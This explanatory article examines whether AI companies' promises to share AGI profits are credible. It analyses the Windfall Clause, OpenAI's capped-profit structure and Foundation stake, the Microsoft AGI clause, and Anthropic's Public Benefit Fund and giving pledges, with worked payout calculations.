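# Can AI firms be trusted to share the gains from AGI, and how can outsiders judge their promises?

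## What AI firms have promised, and to whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, though firms define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Experts also disagree on the definition, as Tech Policy Press pointed out during the dispute over OpenAI's legal structure.

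Several companies trying to build AGI have said that much of the resulting wealth will go to the public. They have also raised enormous sums from investors, who expect their returns to come from the same wealth. A benefit promise is a statement by a firm or its founders that others will receive a share of the gains from advanced AI. The number of these promises has grown since 2018.

### Why anyone expects a windfall

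In this debate, a windfall means profits so large that a firm could not earn them without a transformative advance in AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set the threshold at roughly 1% of the world's yearly economic output, or somewhat more than a trillion dollars in profits a year today. They thought such profits unlikely but not implausible.

The argument that the gains from AGI might go to only a few people or firms starts with wages. If software takes over work that employees do now, their wages would go to whoever owns the software. Digital markets also tend to have only a few sellers, because serving one more customer costs so little. And AI systems are increasingly general, so a firm can use what its system learned in one industry in others.

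O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that none of this is certain. Skills may transfer poorly between fields, which would produce many separate monopolies instead of a single dominant firm. AI that needs less data would help smaller competitors. AI firms also compete with one another. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quoted an analyst who thought OpenAI was losing ChatGPT's early lead to Google and Anthropic. If several firms sell nearly the same thing, they will undercut one another, and much of the gain will reach customers as low prices. The world could then get very rich from AI without any firm earning a windfall, and a promise to share the windfall would pay nothing.

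O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper that came before the report, that firms should commit before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The promise is cheap at that stage because the firm will probably never have to pay. They compared it to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later exercised them for a gain of over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for running a small start-up, but the options were a reasonable bet in 2005. American courts judge directors' decisions by how things looked at the time, so a board can lawfully sign away part of a fortune that it does not expect to make.

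That argument weakens as the fortune becomes more likely. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June 2026, according to O'Brien. Its rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put its own value at $965 billion after a funding round in May (Anthropic 2026). Those prices are hard to explain unless investors already see a serious chance of very large profits. A firm that gives away shares today is giving away something with a market price. This makes the promise more expensive, so outsiders can infer more from it.

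### Four kinds of promise

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguished three ways to share the benefits of AI: sharing the resources that go into it, such as computing power and data; sharing access to the finished systems; and sharing the money. Much of what firms say about benefiting everyone concerns access. For example, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, made it an OpenAI goal to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Access may well matter more to most people than a cheque would. But these companies sell access, so they would want to spread it widely even if they had promised nothing. Promises about money are a better test of their willingness to share, and they come in four kinds.

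**Returns to investors.** In 2019 OpenAI told its first outside investors that they could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the limit took effect. Such promises determine how much is left for everyone else.

**A corporate share for the public.** A firm can set aside some of its own stock or profits for the public. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new company, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, as it announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

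**Founders' personal pledges.** Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). These pledges are personal, so the company owes nothing if a founder changes their mind.

**Support for redistribution by government.** OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about a 5% public stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also suggesting that other leading AI companies each hand over 5%. The government would have to accept such an offer, and the wider version would also need the agreement of rivals, who have not given it.

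Some statements do not fit anywhere on this list. For example, Altman and Pachocki wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. This does not guarantee anyone a share, and they did not specify an amount or a means of payment.

Adding different kinds of promises together can also produce a total that looks firmer than it is. ABC News reported Anthropic's estimate that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". That figure combines the company's fund, the founders' pledges, and stock that employees give and Anthropic matches. It therefore depends on promises by many people, some of whom may not keep their word.

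The other large developers have promised much less. Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone", which Dennis and colleagues cite as an example of benefit sharing in a company's stated aims, but it specifies no sum or recipient. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI) have made no prominent promise to give the public a stated share of AGI profits, though a less visible one could exist. Google and Microsoft also stand to gain as shareholders in other developers. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and both companies bought Anthropic stock in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put Google's holding at 13.4% of Anthropic.

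### How the promises developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the basic idea, which he called a windfall clause, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A firm could pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that to all of humanity. He noted that adopting the clause would cost a firm almost nothing, because almost no firm would ever reach the ceiling.

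OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, published its Charter in 2018. The Charter's first principle is "Broadly distributed benefits", under which OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This was strong language, because a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. But the commitment under that principle is about how people use AGI and who gains power from it. OpenAI did not mention profits or specify what share of the gains anyone would receive.

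A year later, OpenAI sought investors because it needed billions of dollars for computing. A nonprofit cannot sell shares or pay out its surplus as profit, so OpenAI (2019) set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Returns to investors and employees were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that excess to be orders of magnitude larger than the investors' part.

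The nonprofit's board also governed the business. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on payouts to investors. This is about as explicit as AI firms' promises have been. In the same announcement, though, OpenAI said that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues turned Bostrom's suggestion into a full proposal, the Windfall Clause. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and OpenAI was among their funders. Under the clause, an AI firm would sign a binding contract with an outside body, the distributor, which would receive the money and spend it for the common good. The amount owed would depend on the size of the firm's profits relative to the world economy. The firm would owe nothing in ordinary times, a token amount as it approached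 windfall profits, and a steeply rising share after that. OpenAI's cap instead depended on how much each investor had already received, and the excess went to a nonprofit in OpenAI's own corporate family, so no outside party held a contract for it.

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in the 2019 paper that it might be better overall for governments to simply tax such profits. They replied that a clause needs only the consent of a few firms, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and that most taxes do not send money abroad. They also worried that firms would use loopholes or clever accounting to avoid paying, and they did not claim to have solved that problem.

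OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and dropped its cap on investors' returns. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control and own stock worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reached a valuation milestone. The Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Its stake of about a quarter of the company replaced the nonprofit's claim to all returns above the cap.

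By the end of 2025, the Foundation's stock and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held, though the comparison is a little unfair because it had held the new stake for only two months.

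OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one too. In explaining why it wanted further safeguards, Anthropic said that this form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. By the time the campaign Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's plans, the capped-profit business had become a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners write most of its rules in an operating agreement. The campaign pointed out that OpenAI's agreement put the charitable mission above investors, and that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such duty by default.

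Anthropic later used an LLC to preserve its discretion, whereas OpenAI had used one to constrain itself. Anthropic wholly owns its Public Benefit Fund, which is an LLC, and said it didn't create a charity because it wanted flexibility between forms of giving. An LLC's restrictions depend on its operating agreement, which a sole owner can normally rewrite.

A month after announcing the fund, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The listing and a private sale alongside it brought in about $119.5 billion before costs, and with it a great many new owners. They do not all own the same thing, because Anthropic has several share classes, which are groups of shares with different rights. Zinner sets them out:

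| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote on general matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | 49.9% between them |
| N | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies | Yes | None |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% |

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The right to the company's money is therefore almost completely separate from the right to make its decisions, and a fund could hold 5% of the stock for the public without having any say in how the company runs.

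### Three questions inside "trust"

People who ask whether they can trust an AI firm to share its gains are usually asking whether the firm means its promise, whether it will be able to pay, and whether anyone can make it pay. An outsider who learns that one of these is true still knows very little about the others.

The sincerity of founders gets the most attention, perhaps because founders are more interesting than contracts. But some critics would object even to a sincere firm if it chose for itself how much to share. Bella DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough for everyone whom AI affects, and she wants the public to decide what the firms owe.

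Even companies worth close to a trillion dollars may not be able to pay what they promise. O'Brien reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all losing more money than they made. Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner counts $70.7 billion of that as due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. Suppliers and lenders get their money before shareholders do, including any public fund that holds company stock. Such a fund can sell shares long before the company makes a profit, but the amount it can give then depends on the share price.

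An investor can use a contract and a lawyer to make a firm pay, but humanity has neither. When a charity makes the promise, the nearest substitute is the state attorney general. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. A founder's pledge or a company's own fund may have no such supervisor.

To judge a benefit promise, an outsider can start with its exact words, including who owes what to whom and which event makes the payment due. The next step is to calculate what the promise would pay at both modest and enormous profits. The outsider can then ask whether the firm would still want to pay once it had the money, and who could change or enforce the promise. After that, they can look at what the firm did with its earlier promises and how large giving pledges outside AI have turned out. The last step is to compare the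 promise with firmer arrangements such as taxes, binding contracts and public ownership. The tests are the same for every firm, but most of the material comes from OpenAI and Anthropic because they have promised and disclosed the most.

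## Working out exactly what has been promised

When one company promises money to another, their lawyers specify the terms in detail. In March 2026 Anthropic agreed to cover its quarterly bills for Broadcom's chip equipment by issuing notes, a form of debt, worth up to $42 billion. The contract became public when Anthropic filed to sell shares, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. The contract even covers what happens if things go wrong, with the notes carrying 9% interest a year if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period".

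Benefit promises rarely contain this much. An outsider can find what is missing by trying to fill in eight blanks.

1. Who promises? A company and its founders are separate in law, and neither has to pay what the other promised.
2. Who benefits? Humanity can't send an invoice. A named charity can at least notice that the money hasn't arrived.
3. What triggers payment? If the event never happens, or nobody can agree that it has, a very generous promise pays nothing.
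4. How much? A percentage is only as good as its base. Five percent of a firm's shares, of its profits and of its revenue are wildly different sums.
5. By when? Without a date, a firm can postpone payment for decades and still say that it intends to pay.
6. At whose discretion? If the promisor decides later whether to pay, it has really only announced that it will think about it.
7. Can the promisor withdraw it? This matters most when the sum has become large, because that is when withdrawing would save the most.
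8. What follows a breach? If the only penalty is bad publicity, the promise depends on how much the promisor minds bad publicity.

Where a promise leaves a term blank, the firm could later pay less without breaking its word. The blank doesn't prove bad faith, since people often announce a plan before they have worked it out.

The answers should come from the most formal document available. American investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, the document a company must give buyers of its new shares, so lawyers check it more carefully than a blog post or an interview. Where they differ, the prospectus is the better guide to what the company thinks it owes.

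### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made this promise and has been unusually specific about the amount. It announced the fund subject to stockholders' approval. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the prospectus shows that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the fully diluted total on June 30. That total includes the shares that would exist if everyone with stock options and similar rights used them.

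However, the shares went from Anthropic to a company that Anthropic wholly owns. American accounting rules generally treat a parent company's stock held by its subsidiary as not outstanding, like stock the parent has bought back. Nobody outside Anthropic gains anything until the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

Anthropic has not yet settled who will benefit. It wrote that it "might explore" large donations to existing nonprofits or direct payments to specific populations, and gave workers hurt by AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. It ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving. That rule covers only the fund. Canelakes notes that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and counts this as policy spending.

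There is no payout timetable either, though Anthropic has said that it will disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Until then, Anthropic has discretion over payouts as the fund's only owner. The company's legal purpose would not force it to make any. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board could pursue this faithfully for years without distributing any money.

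As the LLC's sole owner, Anthropic could probably take the shares back, unless it has bound itself not to in terms it has yet to publish. It is also hard to say what would count as a breach, because without a payment date or a named recipient, there is no particular day on which the fund will have failed to pay somebody.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Canelakes calculates that this would put the next addition near $124.50 a share.

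The steps after that are ambiguous. If every step equals half of the original $83, the next two come at $166 and $207.50. If every step is 50% above the last one, they come at about $187 and $280. The difference matters most at high prices. If the share price rose tenfold and the board took every step, the fund would hold 41% of the company with equal steps and 15% with compounding steps. Equal steps would give the fund 95% of Anthropic once the price had risen about 24-fold, which no board is likely to have intended, so the compounding version seems more plausible.

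The board may decline in either case. A company's board can usually propose giving away stock whenever it likes, so the 2% steps add little to its powers. But they will prompt people to ask why the board hasn't acted, which may be useful.

### The employee donation match

Anthropic's donation match involves two promises, one from the employee, who pledges stock to charity, and one from the company, which adds more. ABC News reported that about half of the staff take part. According to Canelakes, who took the ratios from the plan Anthropic filed with its prospectus, the company adds three shares for each share a longer-tenured employee gives and one for each share a newer employee gives.

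TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from Anthropic. If Anthropic matches every pledge in full, at either three-for-one or one-for-one, about $15 billion of the pledged stock, or roughly two-thirds, must come from longer-serving staff on the three-for-one terms. A match at today's one-for-one ratio for newcomers would produce much less.

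The trigger is an employee handing over shares. But Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Most holders face a lockup (a ban on selling after a listing) of up to 180 days, which may end early once Anthropic has reported its results for the first quarter of 2027.

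Even then the money may not reach a working charity for some time. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor later recommends grants. The donor can't take the money back, but these funds have no annual payout requirement, so it remains uncertain when a working charity will receive it.

Employees have most of the discretion, since they choose whether to give and which causes to support, so Anthropic can't decide alone how much it will pay. It also can't easily deny the promise, because the ratios are in a written plan that hundreds or thousands of its employees have read and acted on. An employee who met the plan's conditions but received no match would have a much better legal argument than a member of the public whom the Public Benefit Fund passed over. That makes the match the firmest of Anthropic's three channels, although it gets the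 least attention.

It also has a visible cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for its giving. Shareholders pay for matched stock by owning a smaller share of the company.

### The founders' 80%

ABC News reported that Anthropic's founders would donate 80% of their wealth. But according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic". There is probably little difference today, because nearly all of their wealth is likely to be Anthropic stock. But if a founder later sells shares and makes a second fortune with the proceeds, a pledge of Anthropic equity might not cover that fortune, whereas a pledge of wealth would.

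Seven co-founders made the promise, and each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Eighty percent of that is about 192 million shares per founder. The promise could mean 80% of what they held at the listing or 80% of what they still hold when they give. Under the second reading, a founder who sold half of their shares first would owe half as much.

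The recipients are "philanthropic causes", which could mean a working charity, a donor-advised fund or the founder's own private foundation. A founder could therefore fulfill the pledge before any money reached the people it was meant to help. The pledge has no trigger or deadline, so a bequest would arguably fulfill it. The founders also face the longest lockup, which lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, though some of their shares are eligible for release about halfway through.

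Withdrawal is the only term that the prospectus makes completely clear. The pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and are not legally binding, so a founder who changes their mind faces only embarrassment.

A careful lawyer would insist on that phrase even if the founders were completely sincere, because Anthropic can't bind its founders' personal property and would mislead investors if it let them think otherwise. The phrase does show that the founders had not made their pledges binding when they took the company public, though they could have, for example by putting shares into an irrevocable charitable trust. Keeping the pledges non-binding is mild evidence of how much flexibility they want, and people who plan to give away billions well have decent reasons to want some.

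### Where the 20% comes from

Outsiders can test Anthropic's figure of roughly 20% for the public good without inside information. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, there are about 16.9 billion shares in total. By Sataua's count, the founders together hold roughly 1.69 billion. TechCrunch used a price of $95 a share in its estimates for employees, so dividing its dollar figures by 95 gives the number of shares.

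| Channel | Shares (millions) | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 | 8.0% |
| Employees' own gifts | 242 | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's match | 558 | 3.3% |
| Total | 2,999 | 17.7% |

The total is a little low, but "roughly 20%" is a fair enough description. TechCrunch may have underestimated the employees' pledges, or Anthropic may have used a smaller share count. Three billion shares would be 20% of 15 billion.

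It is a less fair description of what the company has committed. The founders' revocable pledges are the largest part, at about 45% of the total. Without them the figure falls to 9.7%. Removing the employees' own gifts as well leaves 8.3% that comes from Anthropic, and most of that is in the fund with no payout date.

The total number of shares has also grown since June. Anthropic valued itself at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares at $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. The fund's 846.8 million shares would be about 4.7% of that total. If Anthropic keeps issuing stock to employees and investors, the percentage will keep shrinking unless the board gives the fund more shares.

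### OpenAI's Charter and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's two main promises fail in almost opposite places.

| Blank | Charter (2018) | Foundation's stake (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | OpenAI, then run as a nonprofit | OpenAI's business issued the stock; the Foundation promises to spend |
| Who benefits? | All of humanity | At first, health research and protection against AI's risks |
| Trigger | OpenAI gains influence over how people use AGI | None for the existing stake; a valuation milestone for more |
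| How much? | No amount | About a quarter of the company, with $25 billion as a first commitment |
| By when? | No date | No date for the $25 billion |
| Whose discretion? | OpenAI's | The Foundation's board |
| Can they withdraw it? | Yes, OpenAI can revise the Charter | The Foundation owns the stock but can change its spending plans |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | State attorneys general can act if a charity misuses its assets |

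The promise of broad benefits in OpenAI's Charter is so general that it would be hard for anyone to prove OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI could be specific when it wanted to. The Charter also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives an example of a trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It gives no such trigger for sharing the gains.

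The Foundation now has stock it can use, which is a big improvement. Taylor emphasised that the nonprofit has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the old cap, it would have had to wait until investors had received their maximum returns. Now it can, at least in principle, sell stock or borrow against it without anyone having to decide whether AGI exists. The uncertainty is now about how the money will be spent. The first $25 billion is about a fifth of what the stake was worth in October 2025, and OpenAI has published neither a schedule for spending it nor a plan for the rest.

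### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

If a firm promises to share the gains "from AGI", someone has to decide when AGI has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years on this problem.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained a licence to its technology. OpenAI wanted the licence to exclude AGI so that a nonprofit would control the most valuable technology. The companies kept the contract confidential, but OpenAI said on its website that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which applied only to earlier systems. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which the company's Charter defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

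That definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on whether physical labour counts. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms a human if it does the job better at ten times the price. OpenAI's board would have settled these questions, although OpenAI was one of the two parties. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from its obligations, while Microsoft had strong reason to want a late one.

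In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that the contract contained both this test and the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter's definition by itself, but Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have passed the profit test, which the parties called "sufficient AGI".

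The dollar test leaves room for interpretation, although it looks much firmer than a definition based on human work. "Capable of generating" is a forecast, and $100 billion over three years is a different claim from $100 billion over thirty. Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence. A system could do nearly every job on Earth and fail the test because rivals sold something just as good for very little, while ordinary office software that dominated its market might pass. The number did track the investors' position, since Microsoft would not lose its access under this test until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due.

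The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. This took the decision away from the interested parties, but the announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would judge.

The same agreement made the decision matter less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032 and would include systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Other terms still depended on AGI alone. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft would also retain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, would retain the exclusive right to offer developers access to OpenAI's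 models.

In April 2026 the companies removed those links too. Under the terms they announced, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would now have little or no effect on payments between them.

OpenAI and Microsoft, with excellent lawyers and many billions of dollars at stake, tried a definition of AGI, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and ended up with calendar dates and a cap in dollars. Microsoft could also object when OpenAI interpreted the terms in its own favor, but the public would have no such representative if a firm promised to pay out after AGI. The firm that owed the money would also decide whether AGI had arrived, and it would gain most by never declaring that it had.

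### AGI, profits or the share price

A promise triggered by AGI could pay out when people need the money. If AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, they will need it then, whether or not any developer has become profitable. A firm also can't use accounting to delay the arrival of AGI, but it can tighten its definition each time a system gets close, or call the system something else. An outside panel helps only if the firm must submit its systems for judgment. Under the October 2025 agreement, the panel would verify a declaration that OpenAI had made, so it would have had no role until OpenAI made one.

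Profit is easier to check, since listed companies publish audited accounts. The Windfall Clause uses profit partly for that reason. But a firm has considerable control over its profits. It can spend the money on data centres, pay staff more in stock, or book earnings in an affiliate that the promise does not cover. A firm can do all of this without intending to evade its promise. Amazon reported small profits or losses for most of its first two decades while its market value passed $300 billion, because it kept investing in growth. A company like that would have paid almost nothing under a profit-based promise during that period.

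In Anthropic's accounts, the charitable expense that Weinberg reported lowers profit even though the company spends no cash. If Anthropic had promised to give once its profits reached a certain level, each gift of stock would have made that level harder to reach.

A share price solves the Amazon problem, because investors pay today for profits they expect later. Anyone can look it up, and executives can't just declare it. But share prices are volatile. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, closed that day at $97.17, and was down to $87.64 by the following Monday. If it had opened about 12% higher, it would have reached $124.50, and people would now be arguing about whether a few minutes above that price entitled the fund to another 2%. Using an average price over several months would prevent that argument.

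A board can avoid a price trigger, though this takes more effort than avoiding a profit trigger. If a company pays a huge dividend or spins off its best division to its shareholders, its share price falls but the shareholders are no poorer. A buyer could also take the company private, after which its shares would have no daily price. An unlisted company's valuation is set in occasional deals with investors, who may care more about other terms than about the valuation.

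According to OpenAI's page on its structure, the OpenAI Foundation has a right to extra stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A brief market mania is unlikely to meet this condition, but the public could wait until about 2040 to learn whether the Foundation gets more.

A date is the hardest trigger to dispute. Anthropic could require its fund to give away a fixed fraction of the fund's shares every year from 2028, regardless of progress towards AGI or changes in the company's profits or stock price. American tax law already has a similar rule for private foundations, which generally must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. That rule does not apply to Anthropic's fund because it is an LLC.

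## Calculating what the promise would pay

A promise can be worth billions in one future and nothing in another, so a single figure is not much use. Outsiders can learn more by writing the promise as a formula and calculating the payment for a small, a large and an extreme outcome. They have to assume values for some of the inputs because nobody knows what AGI will earn, but the exercise is useful because it shows how the payment changes with those inputs.

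### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues designed their payment schedule like an income tax. The firm measures its annual pre-tax profit as a share of world economic output, and each band of profit has its own rate.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Take a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9%, then 20% of the last 1%:

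(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209% of world output

That is about 10% of the firm's profit. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, a round number close to today's. The firm earns $2.4 trillion and pays $251 billion a year. Here is the same calculation for some other invented profits:

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Part of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing | 0% |
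| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

The second row shows that a firm could earn $1.2 trillion in a year, far more than any company ever has, and still owe less than 1% of it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about 1% of what it earns.

The payments start low for three reasons. If the amount owed jumped at some threshold, a firm near it would have a motive to keep its profits just below it. Small early payments would also let everyone check that the arrangement works. And a firm that had been paying for years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, too low to owe anything. Its pre-tax profit has since passed $130 billion, so on these numbers it would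 owe roughly $100 million a year.

A payout of $251 billion a year would come to about $30 for each person on Earth, or about $740 for each American if only Americans received it. Neither amount replaces a salary, although $30 matters much more to someone living on $2 a day. A firm would have to get well into the extreme range before the clause could support people who had lost their jobs, unless the money went only to them.

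A promise also has an expected value before anyone knows whether the windfall will come. In their shorter paper, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion every year from then on. They discounted the payments at roughly 10% a year, because money due decades from now is worth much less today, and got an expected cost of $649 million. The result is sensitive to the discount rate, and a rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion. Either amount was roughly comparable to what a generous company already gave. The drug maker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year.

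Suppose, to better fit 2026, that a firm has a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year, starting in about ten years. At the same discount rate, the expected cost is about $97 billion, roughly 150 times the 2019 estimate.

### OpenAI's cap against the Foundation's stake

To compare OpenAI's old structure with its new one, let V be all the money the business will ever be able to pay its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit got the remainder, V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has owned 26% of the company, so it gets 0.26V. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft kept 27%, and employees and other investors had about 47%.

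The two formulas give the same answer when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C ÷ 0.74. If C is $1 trillion, they match when V is about $1.35 trillion.

| V | Nonprofit's part under the cap (C = $1 trillion) | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
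| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The last value of V comes from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who applied the economist Anton Korinek's models of what AGI could be worth. The commentator Mowshowitz quoted the figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and called the calculation "deeply silly". He still thought that most of the money OpenAI might make, across all its possible futures, lay in profits above $1 trillion.

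So the Foundation does better with its stake if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success, and much worse if OpenAI does what it was founded to do. Suppose V will be either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, with C at $1 trillion. The cap then pays more on average if the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4%. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy should therefore prefer the stake, but OpenAI's own leaders have never talked as if the chance were below 4%.

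The stake does pay sooner. If the business paid out $200 billion a year, a 26% owner would collect $52 billion a year, starting in the first year. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing for the first five years, and its total would have overtaken the stake's only in the seventh.

These comparisons also assume that V is the same under both structures. If the cap had discouraged investors, OpenAI might have raised less money and built a smaller business. But a $10 trillion company pays the Foundation $2.6 trillion through its stake, and under the cap a $3.6 trillion company would have paid the same. The cap would therefore have had to cut OpenAI's value by almost two-thirds before the public received less.

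#### Why nobody outside knows C

OpenAI has never published a list of who invested how much and at which multiple. In 2019 it said only that it expected later rounds to have lower limits than the first round's 100 times. A $1 billion investment adds $100 billion to C at 100 times, but only $10 billion at 10 times.

The profit test for AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft suggests that the earliest investors could claim about $100 billion. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, estimated the whole cap at about $272 billion, which Mowshowitz cites but thinks was too low even at the time. If C is $272 billion, the break-even value drops to about $368 billion. OpenAI was worth more than that, about $500 billion, when it restructured. If it had paid out $500 billion over its life, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion under the cap, compared with $130 billion from its stake.

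A company's valuation differs from V because it averages over possible futures, and people arguing about the deal tend to misunderstand each other on this point. Ignoring discounting, a company that will certainly pay out $500 billion is worth $500 billion, and so is a company with a 1-in-20 chance of paying out $10 trillion and otherwise nothing. The 26% stake is worth $130 billion in both cases. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim is worth nothing in the first case and $450 billion in the second.

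Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thought a figure over $500 billion was plausible. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the exchange. An outsider cannot calculate the loss without knowing C and estimating the odds of an enormous outcome. But OpenAI had raised its money by telling investors that such an outcome was possible, so the old claim seems unlikely to have been worth only $130 billion unless C was far larger than the estimates.

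#### Dilution and the warrant

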